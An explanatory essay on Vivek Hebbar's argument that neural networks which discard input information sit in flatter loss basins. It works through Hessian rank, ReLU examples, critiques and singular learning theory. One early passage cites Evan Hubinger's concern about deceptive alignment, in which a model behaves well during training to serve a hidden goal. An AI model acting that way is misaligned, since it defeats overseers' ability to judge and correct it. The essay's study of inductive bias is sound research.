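# "Information loss implies basin flatness": Vivek Hebbar's argument about which networks training finds

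## The argument and the ideas needed to judge it

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights and biases, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its outputs match a set of examples. Usually many settings of these numbers match the examples equally well but can give different outputs for inputs outside the examples. In *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, Vivek Hebbar (2022) proposed a partial answer to which setting training reaches. He argued that networks that discard information about their inputs are in flatter and larger regions of low error, so training should tend to find them.

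The disagreement between settings can be large. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) to sort strings of brackets into valid and invalid. Every valid training string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested correctly, while every invalid one failed both tests. A model could therefore classify every string correctly by either counting brackets or checking the nesting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. On strings such as `)(`, where the counts match but the nesting fails, one cluster of models accepted nearly all of them, as counting would predict, and another mostly rejected them. A small group of one-layer models judged strings by the first bracket alone. Among the deeper models, the rule a model learned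 depended partly on the random seed.

### Loss, basins and inductive bias

Each possible setting of a network's N weights and biases is a point in an N-dimensional space, called its parameter space. The loss measures how badly each setting fits the data. Here it is the squared error, which is the squared difference between output and label, summed over the k training examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, starts at a random point and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the loss on a sample of the data.

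SGD adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the loss. A basin is the region of parameter space around a solution where the loss stays low, and its volume is the amount of parameter space in which the loss stays below a chosen tolerance. The loss can rise steeply in one direction and gently in another. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. A zero eigenvalue means that the loss has no curvature in that direction.

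Inductive bias is whatever makes training find one solution rather than others that fit the data equally well. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines it as "the factors other than the data that influence the solutions they discover", and adds that these factors remain poorly understood for neural networks. A common hypothesis, which *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) repeats, is that SGD prefers "simpler" solutions. This hypothesis doesn't specify what "simpler" means, and Hebbar's argument is one attempt to find a measurable proxy for simplicity.

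A model with two weights illustrates most of this. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, trained the linear model ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on a single example, with inputs 1 and 1 and label 2. The loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2, including at (0, 2) and (1, 1). On inputs 3 and 1, the weights (0, 2) give 2 and the weights (1, 1) give 4, so only (1, 1) does addition. Every entry of the Hessian is 2, and its eigenvalues are 4 across the line and 0 along it. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights quickly reached about (0, 2). They then drifted to (1, 1) only because the setup included weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

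### Where the argument comes from

On 21 May 2022, Hebbar posted the argument on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, with a short version for advanced readers. He wrote it in SERI MATS, a program in which the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) paired aspiring alignment researchers with established ones. His mentor was Evan Hubinger.

Hubinger explained why inductive bias matters for safety in a talk to the program's fellows, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* If two models behave identically throughout training, inductive bias alone determines which one training produces. His everyday example is a classifier trained on blue objects of one shape and red objects of another. When the colors are swapped, the classifier could go by color or by shape, and in practice it goes by color. He worries about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in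 training because passing training serves some other goal.

Hebbar first thought that simple circuits directly caused flat basins, a circuit being the set of connected elementary operations through which a network computes its answer. He later came to think the connection was indirect, because simple circuits go along with discarding information, and discarding information makes basins flat. By the time he posted, recent experiments had made even that connection seem weaker to him, and he described himself as very uncertain. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, which he wrote with Hubinger later that year, still includes an information-loss term as one possible part of a formula for inductive bias.

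### How examples remove dimensions

A network with N parameters has an N-dimensional parameter space. Fixing the network's output on one input normally removes one dimension, so the parameter settings that give that output form a surface of dimension N−1. Fixing the output on a second input gives another such surface, and the settings that satisfy both conditions lie where the two surfaces cross, which normally has dimension N−2. After k examples, N−k dimensions normally remain. This count makes sense when N is greater than k, which is what "overparameterized" means here.

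A manifold is a space that looks flat up close, such as a smooth curve or surface. Hebbar calls a set of settings that produce the same outputs on every training input a behavior manifold. He calls it a solution manifold if those outputs also match the labels, so that the loss is zero. One dataset can have several disconnected solution manifolds, and the argument is about which of them training reaches.

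The alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave a simple illustration in a comment on Hebbar's post. A linear model's output is θ·x, the sum of each weight times its input. Fitting an example with input x and label y requires θ·x = y, which is one linear equation in the weights. With N weights, k independent equations leave N−k directions in which the weights can change without affecting the fit. For a model with three weights and the single example (1, 1, 1) with label 3, the solutions form the plane w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 3. Adding the example (1, 0, 0) with label 1 reduces the plane to a line. Adding (2, 2, 2) with label 6 instead leaves the plane unchanged, because the new equation is the old one doubled. The solutions then have two dimensions, although subtracting the number of examples from the number of weights would give one.

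One reader objected to Shah that examples which add no constraint look like redundant data rather than lost information, and Shah agreed that the name "information loss" fits poorly. The objection is fair for a linear model, where the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is just the input, so any dependence between examples comes from the data and is the same at every solution. In a neural network, the gradient changes from point to point in parameter space, so two solutions to the same data can have different numbers of free directions. In Shah's example, one has N−k and the other has N−k+5. Hebbar is trying to explain this difference between solutions.

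### From gradients to flat directions

Hebbar's tool for finding the extra dimensions is the behavioral gradient, the vector of derivatives of the network's output on one training input with respect to all N parameters. Put the k behavioral gradients side by side as columns and they form an N-by-k matrix, G. (Its transpose is the Jacobian of the textbooks.) The rank of G is the number of linearly independent columns. A step along a behavior manifold leaves every output unchanged, so it has to run perpendicular to every behavioral gradient. Hence

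dimension of the manifold ≤ N − rank(G).

With k independent gradients, the basin's dimension is at most N−k. If two constraints have parallel gradients, they coincide to first order, so the rank drops and this upper bound rises.

The same matrix also determines the curvature of the loss at zero loss. Differentiating the summed squared error twice gives 2GGᵀ plus terms that are each multiplied by some example's error. At zero loss every error is zero, so the Hessian is 2GGᵀ. The loss then has zero curvature in a direction if and only if that direction is perpendicular to all the behavioral gradients. In the three-weight model, the independent pair of examples gives Hessian eigenvalues of about 6.83, 1.17 and 0, and the parallel pair gives 30, 0 and 0.

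The ceiling can rise without the manifold getting bigger. In a footnote, Hebbar describes a case with three parameters and two inputs. The output on input 1 is constant on spheres around (−1, 0, 0), and the output on input 2 is constant on spheres around (1, 0, 0). The two spheres of radius 1 touch only at the origin. The gradients there point in opposite directions, so the rank is 1 and the ceiling is 2, but the manifold is a single point, with dimension 0. Suppose the outputs are the squared distances from the two centers and both labels are 1. A sideways move of length t from the origin makes each output 1 + t², so the loss is 2t⁴, which rises with t even though its curvature at the origin is zero. Comparing such basins requires singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with degenerate points like this one.

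### What mathematicians already knew

Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, had already proved the N−k count for networks with smooth activation functions and more parameters than examples. After an arbitrarily small change to the labels, if necessary, the zero-loss set is either empty or a smooth manifold of dimension N−k. At every point of such a manifold, the Hessian has k positive eigenvalues and N−k zero eigenvalues. A commenter pointed out to Hebbar that his key result is a standard fact of differential geometry, the submersion theorem. Hebbar replied that the mathematics was only a preliminary to his real claim.

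The word "generically" is important to that claim because Hebbar is interested in solution manifolds with more than N−k dimensions, which are the exceptions Cooper removes by slightly changing the labels. Musat proves a version in which, for almost every dataset, G has full rank at every zero-loss point. In the three-weight model, for example, changing the label 6 to 6.01 makes the two equations contradict each other, so the whole plane of solutions disappears. Solutions that discard information can be just as sensitive to the labels. If a feedforward network, in which each layer takes input only from the layer before it, gives two inputs identical activations at some layer, it must also give them the same output. It can then fit both exactly only if their labels are equal.

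Real labels are often exactly equal (thousands of photographs can all carry the label "cat"), so the theorem does not rule out the exceptions. It does show that they depend on structure in the data, because the exceptions would essentially never occur if labels were drawn at random from a continuous range.

### The five links

With these pieces in place, the argument comes down to five links.

1. Information loss makes behavioral gradients linearly dependent. Information loss, in Hebbar's sense, means that the network gives different training inputs identical activations at some intermediate layer. The derivatives with respect to all later parameters then coincide, and the gradients can differ only in their entries for earlier layers.
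2. Linear dependence gives flat directions in the loss and allows a higher-dimensional solution manifold.
3. Higher-dimensional solution manifolds have larger basins.
4. SGD favors larger basins.
5. Knowing which solutions have large basins therefore helps predict what kind of policy (a rule for turning inputs into actions) or goal training produces.

Link 2 is a mathematical result, provided the loss is zero. Hebbar explained in the comments that the Hessian and G have equal rank at zero loss, and that a high-dimensional manifold implies a low-rank G. He also noted that a low-rank G often, but not always, implies a high-dimensional manifold.

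Only part of Link 1 is exact. The later derivatives coincide exactly, but what happens in the earlier layers determines whether the whole gradients become dependent. Whether trained networks discard information this completely is an experimental question, and Hebbar later stopped believing that the exact form of the claim applies to practical networks. For the converse, he claimed only that low rank strongly suggests information loss.

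Stating Link 3 mathematically requires a measure of size. Solution manifolds generally extend to infinity, so Hebbar compares their dimensions instead of their literal volumes, "all else being equal". For intuition, consider a cube of side 1. The points within 0.01 of a flat plane across the middle fill about 0.02 of the cube, while the points within 0.01 of a straight line through the middle fill about 0.0003, some 64 times less. This comparison assumes the same width of 0.01 in both cases, an assumption covered by "all else being equal".

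Link 4 is empirical. The idea behind it is called the volume hypothesis, and it is appealing because small differences in flatness become huge differences in volume in high dimensions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that in a network with N parameters, a minimum twice as flat along every parameter occupies 2ᴺ times the volume. For a thousand parameters, that is a factor of about 10³⁰¹. But SGD starts at a particular point and follows a slope, rather than drawing points at random from parameter space. Some statements of the hypothesis don't mention SGD. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) defines it as the claim that, among weights with zero training error, those that also do well on new data take up a large volume. One could accept that claim and still doubt that SGD finds solutions in proportion to their volume. In 2022, Shah thought there was some evidence that SGD prefers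 flat basins but did not find it conclusive, and he added that he did not follow the area closely.

Link 5 is also empirical, and it is the furthest from the geometry. All the points on a solution manifold produce the same outputs on the training inputs but may produce different outputs on any others, so a basin's size predicts a policy only if size correlates with behavior on new inputs. Showing this for Li and colleagues' bracket models would require working out in advance whether the counting solutions or the nesting solutions have larger basins, and then finding that the trained models split accordingly.

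## How to check whether discarded information produces flat directions

The first two of Hebbar's five links concern a given network and a given set of examples, so a reader can test them by hand, without training anything. The test compares two solutions to the same data, one that discards information about the inputs and one that keeps it:

1. Confirm that both solutions have zero loss.
2. Write down the hidden activations for every training input and note which inputs share them.
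3. Compute the behavioral gradient for every input and put the gradients side by side to form G.
4. Find the rank of G. N minus the rank is the largest dimension the solution manifold can have at that point.
5. Find the directions u with Gᵀu = 0, and check whether the loss really stays at zero along them.

If link 1 holds, the solution that discards information has the lower rank. If link 2 holds, its parameters can also move in more directions while the loss stays at zero.

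The same steps work on larger networks. In *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc built G with ordinary backpropagation and found that computing its rank is the slow step. They call this rank the batch functional dimension. *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (2024) describes this dimension as the local number of effective trainable parameters for a set of inputs.

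### Why the rank of G counts flat directions

Every direction along a behavior manifold is perpendicular to all the behavioral gradients, so the manifold's dimension is at most N − rank(G). It equals N − rank(G) if the rank is constant near the point. For fully connected networks of ReLUs (units that output max(0, z) for an input z), Bona-Pellissier and colleagues proved that the rank is constant near almost every parameter setting. They also proved that, outside a set of zero volume, the rank depends only on the activation pattern, meaning which neurons are on for which inputs.

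The Hessian and G have the same rank at zero loss, and this doesn't depend on using squared error. Write the loss as a sum of terms ℓᵢ(fᵢ), where fᵢ is the output on example i. Differentiating twice gives

Hessian = G D Gᵀ + Σᵢ ℓᵢ′(fᵢ) ∇²fᵢ,

where D is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the second derivatives ℓᵢ″(fᵢ). At zero loss every ℓᵢ′ is zero, so the curvature in a direction u is Σᵢ ℓᵢ″(gᵢ·u)², where gᵢ is the behavioral gradient for example i. If every ℓᵢ″ is positive, this is zero only when u is perpendicular to all the gradients. Any loss that curves strictly upward in the outputs would therefore do. The fourth power of the error would not, because its second derivative is zero at a perfect fit.

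Step 1 matters because the Hessian and G can have different ranks where some error remains. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, its output is θ², and the label is −1. The loss (θ² + 1)² has its minimum at θ = 0, where the derivative of the output is zero, so G has rank 0. The second derivative of the loss there is 4, so the Hessian has rank 1.

A low rank is also uninformative at a minimum where some error remains. The gradient of the squared-error loss is 2Ge, where e is the vector of errors. This gradient is zero at a minimum, so if e is not zero, the gradients in G's columns must be linearly dependent, whether or not the network has discarded any information. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues, 2023) uses the same fact in the other direction to show that a point where the loss gradient is zero and G has rank k must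 have zero loss.

### Two solutions to the same four examples

Consider a network with one input and two hidden neurons,

f(x) = v₁ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + v₂ReLU(w₂x + b₂) + c,

which has N = 7 parameters. The training inputs are −2, −1, 1 and 2, with labels 0, 0, 1 and 2. Solution A has v₁ = v₂ = ½, w₁ = w₂ = 1 and all biases 0. Solution B has v₁ = 1, w₁ = 1, b₁ = 3, v₂ = 1, w₂ = −1, b₂ = 0 and c = −3. Both fit all four labels exactly.

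The derivative of the output with respect to vᵢ is the activation of neuron i. The derivatives with respect to wᵢ and bᵢ are vᵢx and vᵢ if the neuron is on, and 0 if it is off. The derivative with respect to c is always 1. With the parameters in the order (v₁, w₁, b₁, v₂, w₂, b₂, c), the activations and gradients are:

| Input | A: activations | A: gradient | B: activations | B: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
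| −2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, −2, 1, 2, −2, 1, 1) |
| −1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, ½, ½, 1, ½, ½, 1) | (4, 0) | (4, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (2, 1, ½, 2, 1, ½, 1) | (5, 0) | (5, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) |

Solution A gives the inputs −2 and −1 the same activations and the same gradient. The gradients for the other two inputs are independent of that one and of each other, so the rank is 3 and the manifold can have up to 4 dimensions. Solution B keeps all four inputs distinct, and its gradients are independent, so the rank is 4 and the manifold can have up to 3 dimensions.

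Both limits are reached. Small changes to solution A don't switch any neuron on or off at a training input, so the nearby solutions are exactly the parameter settings with c = 0, v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ = 1 and v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ = 0. Three independent equations in seven unknowns leave four dimensions. Near solution B, the conditions are v₁w₁ = 1, v₁b₁ + c = 0, v₂w₂ = −1 and b₂ = 0. These four equations leave three dimensions.

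Two of the free directions at each solution don't depend on the data, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weight and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number never changes the output of a ReLU network. Solution B has one more free direction, which raises b₁ and lowers c by the same amount. Solution A has two more. The first shifts some of the slope from one neuron to the other, and the second moves the two biases by equal amounts in opposite directions.

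Rescaling is also a reason to look at rank rather than total curvature, because it can change the total without changing the function. The Hessian's eigenvalues add up to 35 at solution A and 152 at solution B, so A looks flatter by this measure. Multiplying both of A's outgoing weights by 10 and dividing both incoming weights by 10 raises its total to about 708, but the function is the same and the rank is still 3. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues proved that such rescaling never changes the rank.

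In this example, links 1 and 2 both hold. The two solutions also give the same output for every input of −3 or above, but at −4, solution A outputs 0 and solution B outputs 1.

### Information loss and low rank can come apart

Link 1 can fail in both directions. For example, f(x) = v(x − w)² + c, with w = 1 and inputs 0 and 2, loses information without having low rank. The squaring unit outputs 1 for both inputs, so later computation cannot distinguish them. But the gradients with respect to (v, w, c) are (1, 2v, 1) and (1, −2v, 1), which are linearly independent whenever v is not zero. In that case, moving w toward one input and away from the other makes the two outputs differ, and small changes to v and c cannot restore both.

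Any linear model with redundant data has low rank without information loss. For instance, the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has rank 1 on inputs (1, 0) and (2, 0), but gives them different outputs whenever w₁ is not zero.

Hebbar asked a commenter whether there were plausible mechanisms for low rank that did not involve information loss. A small case in Bona-Pellissier and colleagues contains one that depends on the solution. Their network has a single hidden neuron, f(x) = v·ReLU(wx + b) + c, and its inputs are 0, 1 and 2. The highest rank G can reach depends on where the neuron is on:

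| Neuron is on for | Highest rank | Inputs with shared activations |
|---|---|---|
| no input | 1 | all three |
| only 0, or only 2 | 2 | the other two |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 2 | 3 | none |
| all three | 2 | none |

In the last row the network loses no information, but the rank is as low as when it merges two inputs, because the network is linear across all three inputs and the gradient at 1 is therefore the average of the gradients at 0 and 2. More generally, inputs with the same activation pattern lie on one linear piece of a ReLU network, and if they have d coordinates, their gradients span at most d + 1 dimensions. In these small networks, low rank therefore goes with using few linear pieces for many inputs, and switching off every neuron is an extreme case.

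### How many inputs have to merge

If m inputs share their activations at some layer, and P parameters come before that layer, the inputs' gradients must be linearly dependent when m exceeds P + 1. Hebbar's stated condition, that m exceeds P, is off by one. Each gradient has P entries for the parameters before the layer, which can differ between inputs, and later entries that are the same for all m inputs. Subtracting the first gradient from the others cancels the later entries, so the differences span at most P dimensions, and all m gradients together span at most P + 1.

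The squaring network shows that the extra one is necessary. Only w comes before the shared activation, so P = 1 and m = 2. The network meets Hebbar's condition, but its gradients are independent.

In *[Short version] Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, Hebbar wrote that precise bounds seemed easy to derive. This is one such bound, but it rarely applies to the early layers of a practical network. A first layer of 100 neurons for 28-by-28-pixel images has 78,500 weights and biases. For the bound to apply, more than 78,501 images would have to produce identical activations, but MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits at that size, has only 60,000 training images.

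ReLUs can produce dependence with far fewer inputs. In solution A, P is 4 and only two inputs merge, so the guarantee doesn't apply. But both neurons are off for those inputs, which makes the early entries zero as well, so the gradients are identical. If m inputs switch off an entire layer of a feedforward network, their gradients are identical, and the rank is at least m − 1 below k. This kind of merging persists under small changes to the weights, whereas in the squaring network, changing w from 1 to 1.01 separates the two inputs.

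### A low rank does not guarantee a larger manifold

Link 2 can fail too, as we saw with the two touching spheres. A simpler case is a model with parameters a and b and output a² + b², trained on a single example with label 0. At the origin G has rank 0, which would allow a two-dimensional manifold of solutions, but the origin is the only solution.

For ReLU networks, the theorem of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues shows that such exceptions have zero volume in parameter space. The solutions usually have zero volume too, so the theorem does not rule out training ending at an exceptional point. This is why step 5 includes a check that the loss stays at zero.

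### Becker-Kahn's critique

Spencer Becker-Kahn, whom Hebbar had thanked for correcting his description of the Jacobian, published a longer critique in September 2022. Becker-Kahn, who was also working under Hubinger in the SERI MATS program, mainly objected that the mathematics amounts to a few lines of calculus and linear algebra that hold for almost any smooth function. Becker-Kahn expected a significant result about deep learning to require facts about networks, such as their layers, their random initialization or gradient descent.

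Hebbar agreed about the written post but said the substantive claim was in the accompanying video, which was about a degeneracy in ReLU networks. The type of network matters for Solution A because ReLUs can switch off for two inputs at once and stay off when the weights change slightly, which an arbitrary smooth function need not do.

In the comments on the original post, Becker-Kahn also warned that "information loss" might be little more than another name for low rank. A function "loses information" on part of an interval if it gives every point there the same output, but that just means it is constant there, so its derivative is zero. The counterexamples above partly answer this concern. Hebbar's information loss concerns changes in the input, while the rank of G concerns changes in the parameters, and information loss and low rank can each occur without the other. Because they are distinct,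 link 1 needs evidence from actual networks.

Another objection was that real training sets often impose more constraints than a network has parameters, which makes N − k negative and the dimension count meaningless. Hebbar replied that he had meant the overparameterized case and should have said so at the start. The dimension count fails outside that case, but the comparison of ranks can still hold. Suppose the seven-parameter network has a hundred training inputs, all above −3 and none exactly 0, with at least two on each side of 0. Each negative input has the label 0, and each positive input has its own value as its label. Solutions A and B still fit perfectly and still have ranks 3 and 4, so their manifolds have four and three dimensions, as before. This works only because the labels follow a function that the network can represent exactly.

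Hebbar judged his post more harshly than these replies suggest. He had given up the exact form of his claim for practical networks. He thought an approximate version might be salvageable, with something like a small determinant in place of low rank, but he doubted its value because he had since found better ways to frame the problem.

There is some evidence that low rank occurs in trained networks. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues trained ReLU networks on MNIST and found that the rank of G typically fell during training. They did not test whether merged inputs caused the fall. Their networks also ended in a softmax, which turns the outputs into probabilities. As those probabilities approach 0 or 1, they become less sensitive to changes in the weights, and this alone could lower the measured rank.

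### What theorems about ReLU networks add

Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, studied the seven-parameter network with an additional ReLU on its output. They counted how many numbers determine the network's function on all possible inputs. In one region of parameter space, it takes five numbers (two bend points, two slopes and an offset), which leaves two free dimensions. In another, it takes two (a bend point and a slope), which leaves five. Flatness can therefore vary greatly between regions of the same parameter space, as Hebbar's argument requires.

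But large excesses may be unusual. Karhadkar and colleagues proved that, for networks with one hidden layer and no biases, all but a small fraction of the possible activation patterns give G its full rank of k on almost every dataset. The result requires at least k weights in the hidden layer, and the number of neurons has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of examples. In full-rank regions, any solution manifold has the ordinary dimension N − k. The proof treats the on-off pattern as a table of coin flips, which is very unlikely to contain the repetition that low rank requires. With ten hidden neurons, the chance that two given inputs each switch off all ten is about one in a million. But training does not choose patterns at random, so the result describes the available regions better than the ones that training reaches.

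Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2020), in *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines*, derived an exact form of the Hessian for networks with one input and one hidden layer. They found that at a critical point (where the loss gradient is zero) with no neuron switching exactly at a training input, the Hessian depends only on first derivatives of the output, even if some error remains. The second derivatives drop out because each is multiplied by a sum of errors that is zero at such a point. (If an outgoing weight is zero, this step also requires the point to be a minimum.) Zero eigenvalues arise from rescaling and from neurons that share an activation pattern, as both neurons do in solution A.

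They also bounded the number of flat directions when every example lies on its own linear piece. With H hidden neurons and k examples, at least a fraction 1 − (2k − 3)/(3H + 1) of the eigenvalues are zero. Counting the columns of G gives 1 − k/(3H + 1), which is a stronger bound when k exceeds 3. For 100 neurons and 10 examples, their bound allows up to 17 nonzero eigenvalues, and the column count allows up to 10.

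*Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann, 2021) proves a bound for networks with several inputs and outputs, one hidden layer and no biases. Under mild assumptions, the Hessian's rank at a minimum is at most rM + MK − M, where r is the number of independent directions in the input data, M is the number of neurons that are on for at least some inputs, and K is the number of outputs. With 784 independent input directions, 100 such neurons and 10 outputs, the network has 79,400 weights and the bound is 79,300. This guarantees 100 flat directions, one for each neuron's rescaling, but does not show which inputs the network merges. In the seven-parameter network, rescaling limits the rank to 5 at both solutions, so it cannot explain why A has rank 3 and B has rank 4.

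Singh and colleagues' exact formulas apply to linear networks. When they computed the spectra of nonlinear networks, they found many eigenvalues that were tiny but not zero. Each of these adds as much to the exact rank as a large eigenvalue does.

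## How to measure a basin when its directions are only nearly flat

Hebbar's third link, that higher-dimensional solution manifolds have larger basins, holds only "all else being equal". The alignment researcher Lucius Bushnaq objected in the comments on Hebbar's post that the steepness of the non-flat directions matters too. He guessed that the basin's volume could differ hugely depending on whether such a direction is extremely steep or rises gently.

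To see how large the difference can be, suppose the loss rises as ht² at a distance t along some direction. It stays below a tolerance ε until t = √(ε/h), which is the basin's half-width in that direction. The basin's volume is the product of its half-widths, times a constant that depends on its shape. Consider two basins in a four-dimensional parameter space. The first is a narrow trough with h = 100 in three directions and one flat direction, cut off at a half-width of 1. The second is a round bowl with h = 1 in all four directions.

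| Tolerance ε | Trough: ε^(3/2)/1000 | Bowl: ε² |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁶ |

At ε = 0.01 the bowl is a hundred times larger, although it contains a single solution and the trough contains a whole line of them. The trough is larger only below 10⁻⁶. (Including the shape constants moves the crossover to about 3 × 10⁻⁶.)

Counting dimensions does give the right order of basin size for the two solutions of the seven-parameter network. The values of h are the nonzero eigenvalues of GGᵀ, and their product is 2.5 at solution A and 26 at solution B. The product of the half-widths in the steep directions is therefore about 0.63ε^(3/2) at A and 0.20ε² at B. If every flat direction has a half-width of 1, solution A's basin is about 32 times larger at ε = 0.01.

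### Measuring features as well as counting them

In August 2022, Callum McDougall, Bushnaq and a co-author restated Hebbar's argument to include steepness. At zero loss, each entry of the Hessian is, up to a constant, the sum over training inputs of the product of the output's derivatives with respect to two parameters. They treated these derivatives, as functions of the input, as the network's "features", so the Hessian's entries are the features' inner products over the data. The number of independent features equals the number of directions that aren't flat, and smaller features give gentler slopes, so the basin is broader when the independent features are fewer or smaller.

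Their example is f(x) = Θ₀ + Θ₁x + Θ₂cos x, whose features are 1, x and cos x. If the training inputs are 0, 2π and 4π, cos x equals 1 on all of them. It therefore duplicates the constant feature, and raising Θ₀ while lowering Θ₂ by the same amount changes none of the training outputs. If the inputs are instead −0.01 and 0.01, the inner product of x with itself is only 0.0002, and Θ₁ can move by about 7 either way at ε = 0.01. Θ₁ is nearly unconstrained, although the network can still give the two inputs different outputs.

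A commenter asked whether "feature" here just meant an entry of the Jacobian, and pointed out that the example is unusually convenient because f is linear in its parameters. In the seven-parameter network, the derivative with respect to v₁ is the first neuron's activation, which most people would call a feature. But the derivative with respect to w₁ is v₁x wherever the neuron is on, and no unit in the network computes that. The algebra still holds, but it doesn't establish which computations make the inner products small.

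### Where flat directions come from

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, partly answered that in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They replaced the labels with the trained network's own outputs, so every trained network has zero loss by construction, even if it made errors on the original labels. They described three sources of freedom in the parameters.

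- Linear dependence among a layer's activations. If some weighted sum of the activations is zero on every training input, adding those weights to the incoming weights of any unit in the next layer changes nothing. Each dependence therefore frees as many parameters as the next layer has units.
- Linear dependence among the gradients that backpropagation passes back to a layer. Each dependence gives one zero eigenvalue of the Hessian for every unit in the layer before. These need not be real free directions, because the loss can still rise at higher order.
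- ReLUs that fire on the same inputs. The network acts linearly on such a group, so its neurons can trade weights with one another. A group of m neurons with independent incoming weights has m² free directions, including the m rescalings that every ReLU network has.

These counts can be checked by hand at solution A. The two neurons have equal activations on every input, which gives one free direction because the next layer is a single output. Their backward gradients are also equal, which gives two more, one for the input weights and one for the biases. Rescaling the incoming weights against the outgoing ones gives a fourth, and the total matches the four dimensions of the solution manifold. At solution B, the counts include the two rescalings but not the third free direction, in which changes to b₁ and c offset each other. Bushnaq and colleagues did not expect their list to be complete.

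Information loss in Hebbar's sense can produce the first kind of dependence. Suppose a layer has 100 units, plus a constant that carries the next layer's biases, and the network maps its training inputs to only ten different activation vectors. The 101 quantities then have at least 91 dependences among them. If the next layer has ten units, at least 910 directions are exactly flat. An overparameterized network normally has N − k flat directions anyway, so these enlarge its manifold only if they bring the total above N − k.

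The activations in a trained network are unlikely to be exactly dependent, so the sizes of their combinations matter too. If a combination has typical size s, the weights that act on it can change by about √ε/s before the loss rises by ε. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore count a combination as free when s is below √ε.

### The exponent λ

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models with this kind of redundancy, measures a basin by how fast it shrinks. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, applied the idea to a single solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε goes to zero,

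V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the local learning coefficient and m is a whole number, usually 1 in simple cases. With m = 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify a point in the basin. A lower λ means that more volume remains at small tolerances.

When the directions don't interact, λ is the sum of their contributions. A direction in which the loss rises as t² has a half-width proportional to ε^½ and contributes ½. A direction in which it rises as t⁴ contributes ¼, and a flat direction contributes nothing. The trough and solution A therefore have λ = 3/2, and the bowl and solution B have λ = 2.

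In general,

rank(Hessian)/2 ≤ λ ≤ (N − D)/2,

where D is the dimension of the solution manifold. The lower bound holds because the loss rises at least quadratically in the directions with curvature, which keeps the basin's width there to order √ε. For the upper bound, which Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, attributes to Watanabe, note that a smooth loss rises at most quadratically near its minimum. The basin therefore includes a tube around the manifold with a radius of order √ε. If the manifold has the full N − rank(G) dimensions, the two bounds meet. Kurumadani works out a three-parameter case where they don't, with one flat direction, one quadratic and one quartic. The bounds are ½ and 1, and λ is ¾.

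Neither bound is a safe substitute for λ. In the plane, the loss L = a² is zero on a line and its Hessian has rank 1, while L = (a² + b²)² is zero only at the origin, where its Hessian has rank 0. The first basin looks larger judged by dimension and the second judged by Hessian rank. But if b runs from −1 to 1, the areas where L ≤ ε are 4√ε and π√ε for small ε, so λ is ½ for both.

With a third parameter, a flatter solution can even have the smaller basin. Let the output be a² + b² + c², with a single training example. If the label is 1, the solutions form a sphere, the Hessian has rank 1 and λ = ½. If the label is 0, the only solution is the origin, where the Hessian is zero, but λ = ¾. At ε = 0.01, the basin around the sphere has a volume of about 1.26, and the basin around the origin has a volume of about 0.13.

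The two touching spheres described earlier are another case where lower rank does not reduce λ. Their loss is 8x² + 2(x² + y² + z²)², so λ = ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1. Changing both labels from 1 to 2 makes the spheres cross in a circle, where the rank is 2 instead of 1, but λ is still 1.

*A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) shows when low rank does lower λ in networks with polynomial activations. Let d be the number of parameters minus the number of directions along which the architecture's symmetries leave the function unchanged. Under mild conditions, λ is at most (d + r)/4 at a point where the Jacobian has rank r. Directions without curvature contribute at most ¼ each, because moving along them changes the outputs only at second order and the squared error only at fourth order. If the function normally determines the parameters up to symmetry and a finite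 number of alternatives, the ordinary value of λ is d/2, so any rank below d lowers it. This guarantee fails in the three-parameter example, which has only one output to constrain its parameters and is closer to Hebbar's overparameterized case.

### Why rescaling changes curvature but not λ

Measuring flatness by curvature has another weakness, which λ avoids. As in solution A, rescaling ReLU units changes the total curvature but not the function, so it can make a solution look arbitrarily sharp.

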